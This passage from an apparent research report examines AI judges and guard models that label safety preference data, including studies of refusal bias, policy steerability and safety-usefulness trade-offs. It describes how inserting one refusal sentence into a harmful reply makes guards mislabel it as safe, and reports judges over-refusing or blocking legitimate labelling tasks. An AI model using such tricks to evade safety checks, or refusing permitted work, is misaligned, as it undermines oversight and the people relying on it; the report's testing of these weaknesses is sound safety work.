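All 11 judges date from 2023 or 2024, and later models may no longer misjudge responses because of an apology. Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models in 2026, including recent ones, and still found the weakness. They inserted a single sentence of refusal into responses that people had labelled harmful and left the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences on each response and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

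Guards trained on the two unbalanced datasets failed on 16% to 38% of the harmful responses in one test set when the refusal sentence was at the start. Sentences that did not refuse anything caused failures on only about 1% to 6%. The effect also appeared when the refusal was in the middle or at the end, so trimming the openings of replies before judging them would not be enough.

Two guards trained on Aegis2, another collection, failed on only about 5%, close to their rate with the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering a different kind of help. The guards differ in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the variety of safe responses protected them, but it is consistent with the label counts.

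Larger models seem to do somewhat better. In the three families that the team tested in two sizes, the smaller guard failed 6 to 7 points more often on average. *Safer or Luckier?* also found in its win-rate test that the smaller judge was more sensitive to apologies in four of the five families.

Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal, and this verdict often stayed the same when the verdict on harm changed. Depending on the guard, 19% to 66% of the changes in the harm verdict came with a change in the refusal verdict, which suggests that the guards don't simply mistake these responses for real refusals. Feng and colleagues found a small set of internal components linked to the shortcut and suppressed them. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. A model can therefore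 detect a refusal without treating it as proof of safety. This repair needs access to the model's weights, which a developer who rents a judge from another company doesn't have.

A guard classifies one response at a time, usually with a fairly small model, so these percentages are not estimates for a current chat model comparing two replies. They do show that the problem persists in models newer than the 11 older judges and varies a lot between models. A developer can run the altered-copy test with few resources on the judge that will do the labelling.

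### Judges and users on real refusals

Planted apologies are useful because the right verdict is known in advance. Most refusals in a preference dataset are real, and it is less clear how much credit a judge should give those. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with those of Chatbot Arena users on the same 49,938 pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena users submit a prompt, read two models' answers and vote for the better one. A classifier with 88% accuracy identified ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

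| Evaluator | Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

GPT-4o chose ethical refusals as the winner almost four times as often as users did (31% versus 8%). Some of that difference arises because both judges declared far fewer ties than users did. For ethical refusals, GPT-4o's tie rate was 22 points lower. If those points had split evenly between wins and losses, its win rate would have been only 19%. Its loss rate was also no higher than the users', so GPT-4o must have favoured the refusals more than users did.

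Pasch also ran a regression that controls for response length, similarity to the prompt and whether the competing answer was a refusal. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 29 with Llama and 20 with GPT-4o. Unlike users, both judges penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones, so they were not lenient towards unhelpful answers in general.

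He calls this a moderation bias and suggests that it comes from the judges' own safety training, though he did not test the cause. The name can mislead, because refusals still lost much more often than they won with both judges. The judges penalised refusals, but less than users did.

### Five ways to answer a risky request

People dislike some forms of refusal more than others. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote and compared five kinds of response to questions that could have an innocent or a malicious purpose, such as a request for some classic jokes. The five were a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that nobody could act on, without saying that anything is missing.

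In one study, 480 participants each received a benign or malicious motive for making a request, and together they gave 3,840 ratings. Participants liked full compliance best. Of the other four response types, partial compliance did best, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

The team then had five leading reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the same kinds of response. They often ranked partial compliance last among the four alternatives to full compliance. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several of the models ranked the bare refusal first. Two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive on a second set of questions, which sound harmful but can be innocent in context, while others ranked it lower.

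Partial compliance is almost the reverse of the apologetic chemtrail tweets, because it withholds the dangerous part and contains no refusal wording. A reward model that had learned to favour refusal wording would undervalue it, which fits what Zheng and colleagues found. But it is also reasonable to mark partial compliance down, because it is deliberately vague and gives users the impression that they have received a full answer. A developer who wants honest replies might prefer an open refusal with an explanation.

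### Whether users are the right standard

Neither comparison shows that the judges were wrong about harm. Chatbot Arena users judge responses to their own requests, so they bear the full inconvenience of a refusal but would often suffer little of the harm it prevents. For example, a person who asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi would like the answer, but the neighbour, who could be harmed by it, does not rate the response. On this view, the ratings of people who dislike being refused are a poor standard of harmlessness, and a judge that penalises refusals less is correctly applying a different criterion.

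The ratings collected by Zheng and colleagues support this view. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, and the motive had almost no effect on their ratings, including those of what was ethically appropriate. This evidence is limited because the participants were playing a role and the team had checked that none of the responses contained anything harmful. Still, a developer cannot use ratings that barely change with the purpose of a request to judge when helping would be dangerous. Pasch takes no side on who is right, and points out that refusals can protect minors and other vulnerable users.

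The argument is weakened, though, by the prompt for his two judges, which asked which answer was better and did not mention safety. Any standard of harmlessness they applied did not come from the prompt. The results are just as consistent with judges that reward refusals that sound principled, whether or not the request was dangerous.

One way to test whether a judge tracks harm or rewards the wording of refusals is to have specialists mark which requests deserve a refusal, without seeing any responses, and then compare the judge's verdicts with users' verdicts in each group. A judge that tracks harm should be more lenient than users towards refusals only where they are warranted. If it is just as lenient when a model refuses to explain how to reset the password on the user's own router, it is rewarding the wording. Asking the judge separately which answer is safer and which is better would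 also show whether it mixes the two questions.

The other way is to vary wording and harm independently, which takes four replies to the same dangerous request. For the wifi example they could be these:

| | Opens with an apology | No apology |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Apologises and declines | Suggests asking the neighbour for the password |
| Harmful | Apologises, then gives hacking instructions | Gives hacking instructions |

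The most informative comparison is between the harmless reply without an apology and the harmful reply with one, because wording and harm then favour opposite replies. Let h be the log-odds that the judge gives a harmless reply over a harmful one when the wording is equal, and let w be the boost from an apology. Then

log-odds for the apologetic refusal over the plain harmful reply = h + w

log-odds for the plain harmless reply over the apologetic harmful one = h − w

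Half the sum of the two log-odds is h and half their difference is w, just as with content and position. Suppose the judge, averaged over both orders, gives the harmless reply a probability of 0.98 in the ordinary comparison and 0.60 in the crossed one. The log-odds are 3.89 and 0.41, so h is 2.15 and w is 1.74. Between two equally harmful replies, this judge would give the apologetic one a probability of 0.85. A test set with only ordinary pairs would produce the 0.98 without revealing this bias towards apologies.

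The calculation assumes that an apology boosts a harmless reply as much as a harmful one. A developer can check this by also comparing the two harmless replies with each other and the two harmful replies with each other.

If w is large, *Safer or Luckier?* suggests replacing the general question about safety with narrower ones, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, or having the judge reason in writing before it answers. The paper tests neither idea. A narrower question seems promising for the wifi pair, since "Does this reply explain how to get into the network?" has the same answer with or without an apology.

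### Judges that decline to label

Some judges give no verdict on harmful material. Two Llama-3 judges gave invalid answers on harmlessness, so He and colleagues could not use them for it. Hosted models add another obstacle, because the provider may run its own safety filter on each request.

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sensitive statements and questions to test whether Gemini and ChatGPT moderate their answers more on their public websites than through their APIs. The team wanted one judge from each company, but Gemini's API cited safety and blocked every attempt to have Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer was more moderated, although the same model had answered those statements for the study. The team therefore used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges.

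How often an AI judge agrees with human annotators can depend heavily on which model is used. When judging which ChatGPT answer was more moderated, GPT-4o matched the human annotators 47% of the time and Claude only 14%. For Gemini's answers, the figures were 49% and 45%.

A judge that blocks only some requests is harder to spot than one that blocks everything, and can do more damage. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to label whether chatbots had refused their users in several hundred thousand real conversations. Where OpenAI's content filter rejected a labelling request, the paper used the label from WildGuard, an open guard model. Together the two models covered about 99% of conversations. Where both gave a label, they agreed on 89% of first responses. But WildGuard counted between 4% and 82% of the responses that GPT-5.4-mini called refusals as compliance, depending on the chatbot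 and the source of the conversations.

A fallback judge therefore supplies the missing labels using a somewhat different standard, and those labels are for text that a filter flagged as objectionable. WildGuard would be an awkward fallback for harmlessness labels, because its developers trained it on WildGuardMix, where every refusal counts as unharmful. The replies most likely to need the fallback would then go to a judge with a known bias towards rating apologies as safe.

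Leaving the missing labels blank also distorts the dataset if the filter reacts to harmful text. Suppose we sample 10,000 pairs from the same model, which refuses dangerous requests 95% of the time. The judge declines to label 2% of the pairs with two refusals and 60% of the pairs with any harmful text (both rates are invented).

| Pair | Before labelling | After labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 9,025 | 8,845 |
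| A refusal and a harmful answer | 950 | 380 |
| Two harmful answers | 25 | 10 |

Although the judge has labelled more than 92% of the pairs, the dataset has lost 60% of the comparisons that could train a reward model to tell harmful text from safe text, and almost all the remaining pairs compare one refusal with another. The missing pairs probably also contain the most harmful text, so the reward model trains on mild examples and has to extrapolate to severe ones. A test set labelled by the same judge won't reveal this, because it will be missing the same kinds of pairs.

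Storing the missing labels as ties would be worse than dropping them. Suppose the judge gives the refusal 0.95 in all 380 mixed pairs it labels, and the developer's software records 0.5 for the other 570. The average label for mixed pairs falls to 0.68, and the score gap that fits this average falls from 2.9 to about 0.75. If the blocked pairs contain recognisably worse material, the reward model can learn that the most dangerous answers are no worse than a refusal.

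A developer should therefore record when a judge declines to label a pair as a separate outcome, and count these refusals by harm area and kind of pair. In the example, labels are missing for under 8% of pairs overall but for 60% of the pairs that contain harmful text, and only the breakdown shows the second figure.

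## When the written safety policy conflicts with the judge's own training

A judge may label pairs by a safety standard it learned in training instead of the one in its prompt. Suppose a mental-health charity wants its assistant to give factual information about self-harm, such as where to find support, and writes this into the judge's safety policy. If the judge's training taught it to treat the whole subject as dangerous, it may apply that standard instead of the charity's. The developer can count the pairs a judge declines to label, but a stored label doesn't show which standard the judge used.

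The learned boundary also differs between models. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of harm, and sorted the answers into types, such as absolute refusal or refusal with stated exceptions. All four gave the same type of rule in only five categories. If a judge ignores the written policy, its labels follow an unwritten one. The developer can't reliably learn that policy by asking the judge, because models in the study that claimed to refuse absolutely often complied with harmful requests.

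### Two steps in a verdict

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split a safety verdict into two steps. The judge first recognises what kind of content a text contains and how severe it is. It then maps that description to safe or unsafe according to the policy. For a text x and a written policy s,

verdict = g(h(x), s)

where h returns the category and severity, and g applies the policy to them. Take the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against". Under the team's standard policy it belongs to the category of violence and hate, but its severity is low because it is neutral information, so the verdict is safe.

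A judge's training affects both whether it recognises banned content and whether it treats that content as a violation. For example, a policy might ban talk of alcohol, and a user might write "alky", a new slang word for it. A judge that doesn't know the word can't recognise the content, and one that does may still call the message safe because its safety training never treated alcohol as a problem.

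A developer can often help a judge that doesn't know a term by explaining it in the prompt. Alloula and colleagues tried this on 194 English prompts with slang or references from after July 2024. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Explaining regional terms in other languages gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew them. Some uncertainty remains even when the judge understands every word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge with a detailed rubric still has to decide whether a borderline case fits it.

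A written policy can conflict with the judge's learned boundary in the mapping from kinds of content to outcomes. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), a policy change can add new labels, change the boundary of an existing one, or change which outcome a kind of content leads to. A charity that starts to permit self-harm resources changes the outcome, and the judge can still recognise such resources exactly as before.

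Research on chatbots' refusals suggests that instructions mostly affect the mapping. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt and measured how often they refused safe and unsafe requests. With z as the function that converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, they calculated

discriminability = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

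criterion = −½ [z(share of unsafe requests refused) + z(share of safe requests refused)]

Discriminability measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower criterion means that it refuses more readily. If a model refuses 95% of unsafe and 20% of safe requests under one prompt, and 85% and 8% under another, its discriminability barely changes, from 2.5 to 2.4, but its criterion rises from −0.40 to 0.18. The actual results were similar. After accounting for the model and the clarity of the prompt, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in criterion but only 8% in discriminability. However, refusing a request is a different task from judging someone else's text, and the three frontier models answered only about 30 requests each in this part of the study.

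An instruction can therefore make a model more or less cautious overall. A harder test is whether it can change what the model accepts on one subject, contrary to the model's training.

### Thirteen judges under five definitions

Alloula and colleagues ran that test on ten general chat models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models built for safety classification. Their main dataset has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and they also used English data. Annotators had recorded the category and severity of each prompt in the team's own datasets, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under a new definition without collecting new labels.

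| Definition in the judge's prompt | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | Left to the judge |
| Standard | Severe content in five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, violence and hate |
| Mixed | As in the standard definition, except that self-harm is always safe and sexual content always unsafe |
| Strict | Any mention of the five categories, even neutral information |
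| Absurd | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

The team measured steerability as the share of texts on which a judge's verdict changes when the definition changes:

steerability = texts with a different verdict under the new definition / all texts

Removing the standard definition changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02 on any dataset, probably because AI companies' safety policies have much in common and the judges had already learned something similar. A judge can therefore score well under a conventional policy without using it.

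The mixed and strict definitions conflicted with the judges' training, and the judges mostly followed their training. On the multilingual prompts, they changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when more than 15% should have changed. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

The 15% benchmark is somewhat harsh because it assumes that the judge's original verdicts were right. A judge that wrongly called a neutral prompt unsafe under the standard definition has no verdict to change when the strict definition makes that prompt unsafe. The judges made many such mistakes, so even one that faithfully applied each definition to the prompts as it understood them might have changed fewer than 15% of its verdicts. The fall in accuracy still shows that the problem is real.

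The absurd definition tested whether the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule at all. Five language models generated 240 examples about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges labelled more than 95% of them correctly. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, two of the safety classifiers, did much worse.

The judges then applied the sports definition to the multilingual prompts. None of these prompts mentions a sport, so the right verdict was always "safe", even for plainly dangerous prompts. Most judges gave that verdict, but Tiny Aya, a small model from the AI company Cohere, and the two Claude models were wrong on 15% to 45% of the prompts, and Nemotron was wrong on more than 15%.

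Alloula and colleagues attribute the results to the strength of the judges' learned boundaries, arguing that a judge is easy to steer when the new definition has nothing to do with its safety training. That fits the sports examples, but it doesn't fully explain why most judges would call dangerous prompts safe. Perhaps an obviously different definition makes clear that the usual one no longer applies, while a familiar definition with two changes looks so similar that the judge applies the usual one anyway. If so, a developer with an unusual policy should put the unusual parts first and state them as plainly as possible, though the study did not test this.

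Judges varied in steerability, and those that adapted well to the mixed definition tended to adapt well to the strict one (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, though both models date from 2025 and their successors may behave differently. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy, so a developer can't rely on a judge's agreement with humans to predict whether it will follow a new policy.

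### Calling the classes 1 and 2

To test whether the idea of safety was causing the trouble, the team removed it from the prompt. The judges sorted texts into Category 1 and Category 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same criteria for each subject. This made little difference under the standard definition, but steerability on the multilingual prompts more than doubled under the mixed and strict definitions. The judges could evidently understand the altered criteria, and used them more when the question did not mention safety.

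The new prompt also had a different layout, which may account for some of the improvement. The original described self-harm as always "low severity" and left the judge to infer that low severity meant safe. The renamed version assigned each kind of content directly to a category. A judge might well reject "low severity" as a description of a message about suicide, yet still put the message in Category 2. A cleaner experiment would keep the direct layout and change only the names.

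A judge can also change its verdict to a wrong one, so a more steerable judge doesn't necessarily produce better labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Text judged | Mixed definition: safe/unsafe | Mixed definition: 1/2 | Strict definition: safe/unsafe | Strict definition: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
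| Multilingual prompts with replies | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| English prompts with new terms | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| English prompts with new terms, with replies | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |

Renaming the classes helped a lot in two of the eight comparisons and made little difference in five. In the remaining one, where judges assessed multilingual replies under the strict definition, it reduced accuracy to chance. Preference datasets contain replies, so developers should test renamed classes on a labelled sample before relying on them.

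Outside safety, judges also tend to fall back on what they know. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had judges mark answers against deliberately wrong reference answers. On science questions, this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, because the model often rejected answers that matched the reference. The effect almost disappeared when the judge itself believed the wrong reference. Larger models did not reliably do better, but GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, compared with 98.6% to 49.3% for the ordinary version. This makes reasoning models promising candidates for applying an unusual safety policy, although following a wrong reference on a science question does not require them to go against safety training.

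### Rewording a policy and changing it

A judge that follows the written policy should change its verdicts when the policy's meaning changes and keep them when only the wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read records of what an AI agent did during a task and decided whether its actions were safe, so the results may not carry over to judging chatbot replies.

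For the wording test, the team rewrote a policy in three ways: by restructuring sentences, by replacing words with equivalents, and by moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning, including the force of its prohibitions and its exceptions. The team also ran the original prompt repeatedly and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed anyway:

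excess change = share changed after rewording − share changed on a plain rerun

For the meaning test, the team compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict policy might count any violation, while the lenient one might count only clear and significant violations.

| Judge | Changed on a plain rerun | Excess change after rewording | Changed from strict to lenient |
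|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

When the policy became more lenient, almost every changed verdict went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy. Rewording it had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Moving the exceptions was especially disruptive for DeepSeek, with an excess of 9.1%. Even for Gemini, changing the meaning altered more than four times as many verdicts as changing the wording, so Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to both with "comparable strength".

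Depending on the judge, between 18% and 43% of changed verdicts came from rewording the policy on cases where the right answer was clear, and these changes are hard to justify. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those changes may have been random, because rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning it with the same wording did.

These judges look far more steerable than those of Alloula and colleagues, partly because of how Weng and colleagues chose the cases. In the dataset behind the meaning test, human labels differ between a strict and a lenient standard for only about 10% of cases. Weng and colleagues drew a 300-case sample in which half differed, to have enough ambiguous cases to study. If the 200 cases in the meaning test had the same mix, the human labels would change on 100 of them. Under the lenient policy, DeepSeek changed its labels on 141 cases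 and Claude Haiku on 64, so DeepSeek changed too many and Claude Haiku too few, though both moved in the right direction. The policy change was also easier to follow, because it adjusted general caution instead of reversing the treatment of a particular subject.

The team combines its results into a single reliability score, which reflects the direction of the changes between strict and lenient policies but not how many there are. A judge that almost ignored the policy could therefore score well. Developers who want a steerable judge should look at the separate figures and measure them with their own policy. When the team repeated the study with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the smallest rewording effect of the four smaller judges to having the largest.

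### A label for a self-harm resource

The charity's policy permits factual resources on self-harm, forbids descriptions of methods, and says that withholding permitted resources makes a reply worse. A user asks where to find help. Reply A gives a crisis line and explains how to ask a doctor for a referral, while reply B declines to discuss self-harm. The policy clearly favours A. (Some policies do not settle the comparison, a separate problem that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests with rubrics that leave trade-offs open.)

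Suppose that a judge with no policy gives A, the useful reply, a probability of 0.30, averaged over both orders. With the charity's policy in the prompt, this rises to 0.40. A judge that fully applied the policy would give 0.90. The log-odds are −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20, so the policy moves the judge about a seventh of the way to fully applying it. A reward model trained on many soft labels like this would learn to score B, the refusal, about 0.41 higher than A, when it should score B 2.20 lower. With hard labels, the policy would have no effect, because B wins with or without it.

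The developer can find out which step failed by asking the judge whether reply A describes ways to self-harm or only sources of help. If the judge answers correctly, it has recognised the content and the error is in the mapping, so explaining the reply in more detail won't help.

One remedy is to take the mapping away from the judge. The judge answers only factual questions about each reply, and ordinary code looks up the result in a table:

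| What the reply does | Rank under the charity's policy |
|---|---|
| Gives sources of help and no methods | Best |
| Declines to discuss the subject | Middle |
| Describes methods | Worst |

If the charity later changes its policy, it can edit the table and reuse the judge's stored answers. OpenAI already separates the steps to some extent. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small classifiers that find content in a domain such as self-harm, and a reasoning model that then classifies it against a detailed taxonomy. The lookup table separates the steps further, but it would work poorly for policies that depend on degree, such as how alarming a description is.

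### Testing the effect on preference pairs

Alloula and colleagues mainly tested the classification of single prompts, and their supplementary experiments added a single reply. Applying their results to preference pairs is therefore an inference, and it is more plausible for some pairs than others. If a judge overestimates the harm of all self-harm content by the same amount, the error cancels when both replies contain such content, so a reply that gives sources of help should still beat one that describes methods. The error matters when only one reply discusses self-harm, as when a useful answer is compared with a refusal.

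A direct test would use pairs for which two written policies favour opposite replies. The charity's policy favours the sources of help, and a policy that bans all discussion of self-harm favours the refusal. Let t be the log-odds that the judge gives reply A because of its training, and let s be the push from a policy. If the two policies push equally hard in opposite directions,

log-odds for A under the charity's policy = t + s

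log-odds for A under the ban = t − s

Half the sum of the two log-odds is t, the effect of the judge's training, and half the difference is s, the effect of the policy. If the judge gives reply A a probability of 0.40 under the charity's policy and 0.22 under the ban, t is −0.84 and s is 0.43. The policy affects the judge's preference, since s is above zero, but training has a stronger effect, so the judge prefers the refusal under both policies. The judge picks the reply that each policy favours only when s exceeds the absolute value of t. This calculation assumes that the two policies push equally hard in opposite directions. If they do, the log-odds with no policy should be close to t, and in this example they are −0.85.

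The experiment should also include a reworded version of the charity's policy, to show how much the verdict depends on phrasing. Every condition should use both orders of the replies, for a total of eight judge calls per pair. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) is a model for this design. It gave five judges each pair under three rubrics and in both orders, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly. However, its rubrics are slightly different requests for better or more accurate answers, so they do not test what happens when a written policy conflicts with a judge's training.

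The developer needs a control for judges that favour refusals on any subject. They could add pairs about a harmless topic, such as resetting a router password, with one policy that permits the topic and another that bans it. If the judge favours the refusal just as strongly on these pairs, it has a general preference for refusing, and its learned boundary on self-harm isn't the cause.

### Judges trained to read the policy

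Developers can also train a judge to rely on the written policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same texts under contradictory policies. A message might violate a broad hate-speech policy but comply with a narrow one, so the model could not learn a fixed label for it and had to use the policy. For some subjects, the team wrote 15 to 25 versions of the policy, some of which differed only in whether they protected a particular group.

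On held-out texts and policies, CoPE had an F1 score of 91% for hate speech, compared with GPT-4o's 87%, and 73% for harassment, compared with GPT-4o's 30%. Both scored 88% on self-harm, so CoPE's training brought no visible advantage on the charity's subject. The developers ran these tests themselves, mostly on their own data. F1 scores also don't show how often a model correctly changed its verdict when the policy changed.

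*Shieldstral* (2026) uses a related method, pairing the same text with the definitions of two similar categories, only one of which the text violates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason from whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* tests them with several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the verdict is right under all of them. This is harder than being accurate under one familiar policy, and the models beat the larger gpt-5-thinking at it. Alloula and colleagues also used the smaller of the two models as a judge, and it did not have the other safety classifiers' difficulty with the sports definition.

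All these models classify texts one at a time. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that is closer to preference labelling, because it ranks several replies in one call according to a principle written in ordinary language.

### The case for a firm judge

Steerability is not always desirable. Under the sports definition, the Claude models were wrong to call dangerous prompts unsafe, but few developers would want a judge to approve those prompts. If someone pastes the wrong policy into the prompt or accidentally reverses a category, a judge that sticks to its training limits the damage. It may also resist a reply that contains a false definition, such as a claim that the policy treats hacking instructions as educational. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are more vulnerable to incorrect information, and suggest that developers may have deliberately made safety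 classifiers resistant to steering.

Weng and colleagues found that adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes to a policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed most often, though 6.8% of them also changed when the prompt stayed the same.

But a judge that resists new policies may still be swayed by other misleading text. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how easily a judge could be steered and how often it changed its verdict when given extra information about a text. Nemotron Safety Guard was the most affected by such information, whether relevant or not, yet was one of the hardest judges to steer to the sports definition.

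A judge's firmness also protects people only where its learned boundary is better than the written policy. The same firmness that might stop a judge from approving instructions for violence might also stop the charity's judge from approving a crisis line. The developer cannot choose which parts of the boundary stay firm, and those parts may change when the judge's provider updates the model.

For labelling preference data, there is a stronger case for a steerable judge, because the developer writes the policy, can test it before labelling begins, and can inspect the labels before training on them. Somebody else may have written the prompts and replies, but the developer controls the rest of the judge's input. Firmness matters more for a filter on a public chatbot, which has to decide immediately and which users can keep trying to mislead. A developer can still protect the few rules that should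 never change, such as the ban on sexual content involving children, by running a separate classifier with a fixed definition and sending any pair it flags to a specialist.

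## When the written safety policy does not settle the comparison

A judge can follow its written safety policy and still need another standard to pick the winner. Suppose the policy is to prefer replies that are safe and useful, and a user asks how phishing emails work. Reply A lists the usual warning signs, and reply B adds a convincing sample email. The sample would help someone who trains office staff, but a fraudster could copy it. The policy doesn't specify how much risk a given gain in usefulness justifies, so the judge has to make that trade-off itself.

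### The weight at which the winner changes

Suppose everyone agrees on how the two replies score out of 10.

| | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 4 |
| Reply B | 6 | 8 |

Let w be the weight on safety, which leaves 1 − w for usefulness. A is 3 points ahead on safety and 4 behind on usefulness, so

A's lead = 3w − 4(1 − w) = 7w − 4

A and B tie when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. A wins if safety has more weight than that, and B wins if it has less. In general, if one reply is s points safer and the other is u points more useful, the winner changes at w = u / (s + u).

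If the policy sets no weights, the safety weight w could be anything from 0 to 1, and A's lead anything from −4 to +3. A more careful judge would not settle which reply wins, because the scores are already exact. A partial rule, such as a minimum safety weight, is sometimes enough. With a minimum of 0.6, A leads by at least 0.2 and wins. With a minimum of 0.5, either reply could still win.

The effect of the weights also depends on the scoring scale. If the judge scored usefulness out of 5, giving the replies 2 and 4, the winner would change at a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.57. Equal weights would then favour A, whereas they favour B when both scores are out of 10.

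Under the strict Pareto rule, a reply that is better on at least one criterion and worse on none wins whatever positive weights the criteria are given. The rule leaves many safety comparisons unsettled, because a harmful answer is often more useful to the person who asked for it. Even in the wifi pair, harmlessness and usefulness favour different replies, although few people would hesitate over the weights.

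### How judges fill the gap

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* separates what a rubric supports from what a judge adds. A rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it allows favours the same reply. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a further premise, such as equal weights, and should declare it. Agreement with the people whose preferences the developer wants to reproduce doesn't show that the rubric supports the verdict, because that agreement may depend on a premise the judge added.

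The team tested whether judges decline to pick a winner when a rubric does not determine one. Six open-weight models, none of which reasoned before answering, received a list of which reply did better on each of five criteria. The team instructed them to apply the strict Pareto rule, to answer "underdetermined" when the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights or majority votes. All six were right on every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

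Many of these choices changed when the team swapped the order of the replies. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same reply in both orders, it always chose the one that won more criteria, even though the prompt had ruled out deciding by majority vote.

Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't recover a rule the policy writer left out. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, judged the actual text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the Pareto rule in its prompt, it never named a winner. When the prompt had no rule for trade-offs, it named one 44% of the time, although it could have answered "underdetermined". In about two-thirds of those verdicts, it gave no premise that would justify the choice.

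Whenever one reply won more criteria than the other, GPT-6.1-sol either named that reply the winner or named no winner. It named a winner in only 5% of cases when each reply won one criterion, but in 96% when the split was four to one. The number of criteria a policy lists on each subject can therefore act as a hidden weight. If a policy lists usefulness, clarity, completeness and tone alongside safety, a dangerous reply could win by four criteria to one.

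The tasks were artificial, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, with criteria like a word limit. A judge might well give safety more weight than a word limit. On real chatbot responses, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported and usually explained the trade-off.

### Applying the same rule to different people's scores

To test whether a correct rule is enough, the team removed the AI judge. They used MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall preference. The team applied the Pareto rule to one person's criterion scores to try to predict that person's overall preference, then repeated the test using the average of the other three people's scores.

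Both versions of the rule picked a winner in 2,707 cases where the person had an overall preference. The rule picked the wrong response in 16 of these cases (0.6%) when it used the person's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the other people's average. Scores from a single other person led to a similar error rate in a similar comparison (29.9%), so averaging was not the cause.

The result shows that applying a rule perfectly does not guarantee agreement with a particular person, because people score the criteria differently. It is weak evidence about the weights given to the criteria, because the Pareto rule produces a winner only when the criteria don't conflict, so the 2,707 cases include no trade-offs under either set of scores. The 28.8% is close to the ordinary level of disagreement between annotators, which was about 27% among OpenAI's contractors. It is not an error rate for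 AI judges or evidence that the other three people were wrong. The 0.6% may also be artificially low, since someone who has just rated a response higher on every criterion will rarely prefer the other one overall.

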